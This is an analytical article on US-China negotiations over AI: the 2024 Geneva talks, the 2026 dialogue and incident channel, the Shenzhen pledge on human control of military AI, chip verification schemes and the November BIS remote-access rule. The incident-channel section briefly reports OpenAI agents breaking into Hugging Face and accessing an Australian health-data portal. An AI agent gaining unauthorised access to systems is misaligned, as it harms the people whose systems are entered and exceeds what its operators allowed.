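President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised talks that opened in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to American export controls.

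Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. He says Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap", and that Chinese officials expected much less from AI than Americans did, so losing control of it seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that China had so little interest in the most powerful systems, and thinks it trails because it lacks computing power. In later talks, evidence of danger might persuade a government that doesn't believe in the risk, but it would do little to reassure one that suspects a trap.

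In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't rule out AI in the systems that detect missiles or advise commanders, so their commitment was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. If an AI warning system falsely reported an attack, as the Soviet Oko satellites did in 1983, and a president believed it, a human would still make the decision to retaliate.

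The promise also required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it didn't seem interested.

### Mythos and the return to talks

The Trump administration's attitude changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China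 reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by July officials were planning a session for September, which would be the first on AI under Trump.

A working model therefore produced a result that the arguments in Geneva had not. But people feared Mythos mainly as a cyberweapon, and Beijing would worry about such a weapon in American hands even if it dismissed the risk of humans losing control of AI.

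Many people on both sides remained skeptical. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls afterward, and it did so in November.

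### The September dialogue

The first session took place during trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had set up the dialogue within the existing trade mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Their teams met in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. Both men are senior enough to get decisions from their leaders, but putting trade negotiators in charge makes it easy to bargain over safety and chips together, which is how the Geneva talks went wrong.

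At the end of the visit, the governments announced further sessions and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested that future sessions could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, as well as terrorists or other non-state groups acquiring cyber or biological weapons. These are sensible starting topics, because neither government gains if such a group obtains a dangerous model.

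*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use its new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that an American account of what Xi accepted can go beyond what China will confirm.

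### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese readout is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) gives an English version, in which Xi said the countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He didn't announce an agreement or mention military decisions. The original Chinese text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence when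 it reports Xi's words and "super intelligence" when it reports Trump's.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next session, as announced in September | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | Humans take part in any military decision, and AI does not carry out major military actions autonomously | AI always remains under human control |
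| Where the Shenzhen account appeared | A television interview | An official readout |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent's account may still be true, since leaders often agree on things in private, but until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is best treated as the American account of the talks.

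Bessent's wording also leaves room for very different policies. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing between two vehicles, while a rule about "major" actions might apply only to the order that starts a campaign. A human can also be "involved" without checking properly. People reviewed the Minab target, for example, but American missiles still hit the school. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

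Later reports have added little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 28 November 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Less than two months before the meeting, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

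Ordinary military contacts are making steadier progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that officials had met in Washington early in November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

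### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has said which incidents it would report through the September channel. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what such a channel would need. The account given by Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, amounts to four requirements:

1. Each government makes its main AI companies report serious incidents.
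2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.
3. Technical staff in both countries, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes, handle the reports.
4. Both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

China already requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, while the United States relies largely on voluntary disclosure and state laws. The threshold for reporting will be harder to settle. Triolo thinks an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country might meet it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give more warning but force each side to reveal more. A useful report on a break-in might have to describe the software flaw that the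 agent exploited, which the government receiving the report could then exploit too.

The channel could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies were American, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until about a week after it ended, so the US government would have had nothing to report in time. The domestic reporting that the channel depends on might have helped more, because if OpenAI had been required to report near misses, the alarm of 27 June could have reached someone with less interest in letting the tests continue.

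If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital, though, Chinese officials might have taken the break-in for an American operation, and a prompt explanation with technical evidence could have stopped them from retaliating. The strongest argument for the channel is that it could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, even though it would do little to prevent AI systems from making mistakes.

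It would help less with a false alarm like the one in 1983. The Soviet leadership could have asked Washington whether missiles were coming, but Washington would have said no even if it had launched a surprise attack. Ground radars gave Petrov evidence that didn't depend on American honesty.

The channel also would not have saved the children at Minab. The mistake came from an old entry in an American database, and Iran would not have been part of a channel between Washington and Beijing. Australia, whose health-data portal an OpenAI agent accessed, would not have been part of it either.

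Exchanging lessons from accidents might do more good in the long run. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air, and the Soviet government kept his death secret until the 1980s. NASA already had research on oxygen fires when it prepared Apollo 1, but a death in the rival programme might have been harder to overlook than a technical report. NASA might still have overlooked it, since the Apollo fire didn't stop the Soviet Union from launching Soyuz 1.

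### Whether anyone can check compliance

Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposes agreements to limit AI development because he thinks the United States could not check whether China was complying. His concern is reasonable, because developers can copy a model in secret and satellite images can't show what a data centre is being used for.

Researchers who disagree with him usually start with the chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use this:

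- Chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training.
- The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model.
- Inspectors examine a sample of the chips and repeat parts of the training, to see whether the record could have produced those fingerprints.
- Governments keep track of chip sales, so that nobody can build up a secret stockpile.

Shavit designed the scheme so that developers would not have to reveal their models or data to a rival. It would still need chips or built-in software that both governments trusted, and inspectors would have to account for the chips that China makes itself. If developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, the scheme would miss those models. These serious obstacles suggest that verification would be difficult and incomplete, but not necessarily impossible.

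Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the Shenzhen understanding. A drone that requires permission to fire may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting. An army could change that setting in wartime, and counting chips would not reveal the change.

How much this matters depends on what each side could gain by cheating. A government has its own reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, even if its rival doesn't. But a state that secretly continued developing AI during an agreed pause might win the race. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while building an enormous secret weapons programme.

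Better technology would not remove Beijing's suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment. Inspections would show foreigners how many chips China had and where it kept them, information Washington would also want for tightening its export controls. American officials worry that China would use the talks to gain an advantage. The Los Angeles Times notes that Washington came to regard the deals on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under Obama as bad for American companies. Some people now expect Beijing to argue that it is behind and ask for concessions.

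### The November chip rule

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, announced a rule that gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad, and BIS (2026) said the rule would stop them from getting around existing restrictions this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

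The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

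BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the administration was divided. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore heads a department that wrote the new restrictions on China. He sees no contradiction, and told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans involved in military operations.

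China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing more controls. The talks continued despite the rule, perhaps because China wanted relief from chip restrictions more than an agreement on AI safety.

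Amodei wants chip controls to allow time for a slowdown, but Bessent says the United States must stay ahead and that its laboratories should keep working at the frontier to defend against Chinese models. If the American lead grows and nobody uses it for testing, the controls will have made China more suspicious without making American models safer. Qian expects a similar outcome and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

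The rule could also help with verifying a limit on AI training, because it will require data centres to find out who owns the companies that rent their chips, and any verification system would need similar records. However, the Chinese government would have to agree to such a system, and it opposes this rule.

### Military AI summits and the United Nations

Efforts to bring more countries into an agreement on military AI have lost the support of the United States and China. Both were among about 60 countries that endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024.

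Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. Its 20 non-binding principles affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and call for risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. Hegseth had signed his memo against "blockers" in testing less than a month earlier, so the American refusal was consistent with Pentagon policy. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

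In the more ambitious United Nations talks in Geneva, countries are trying to agree on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans lasers designed to blind people. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In late 2025 more than 150 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on such weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva negotiators were due to report to a conference reviewing the treaty in November 2026.

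China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under the definition it submitted in 2018, a weapon is fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone that chose its own targets would therefore remain legal if it had a working off switch. China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, whereas Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit in Shenzhen.
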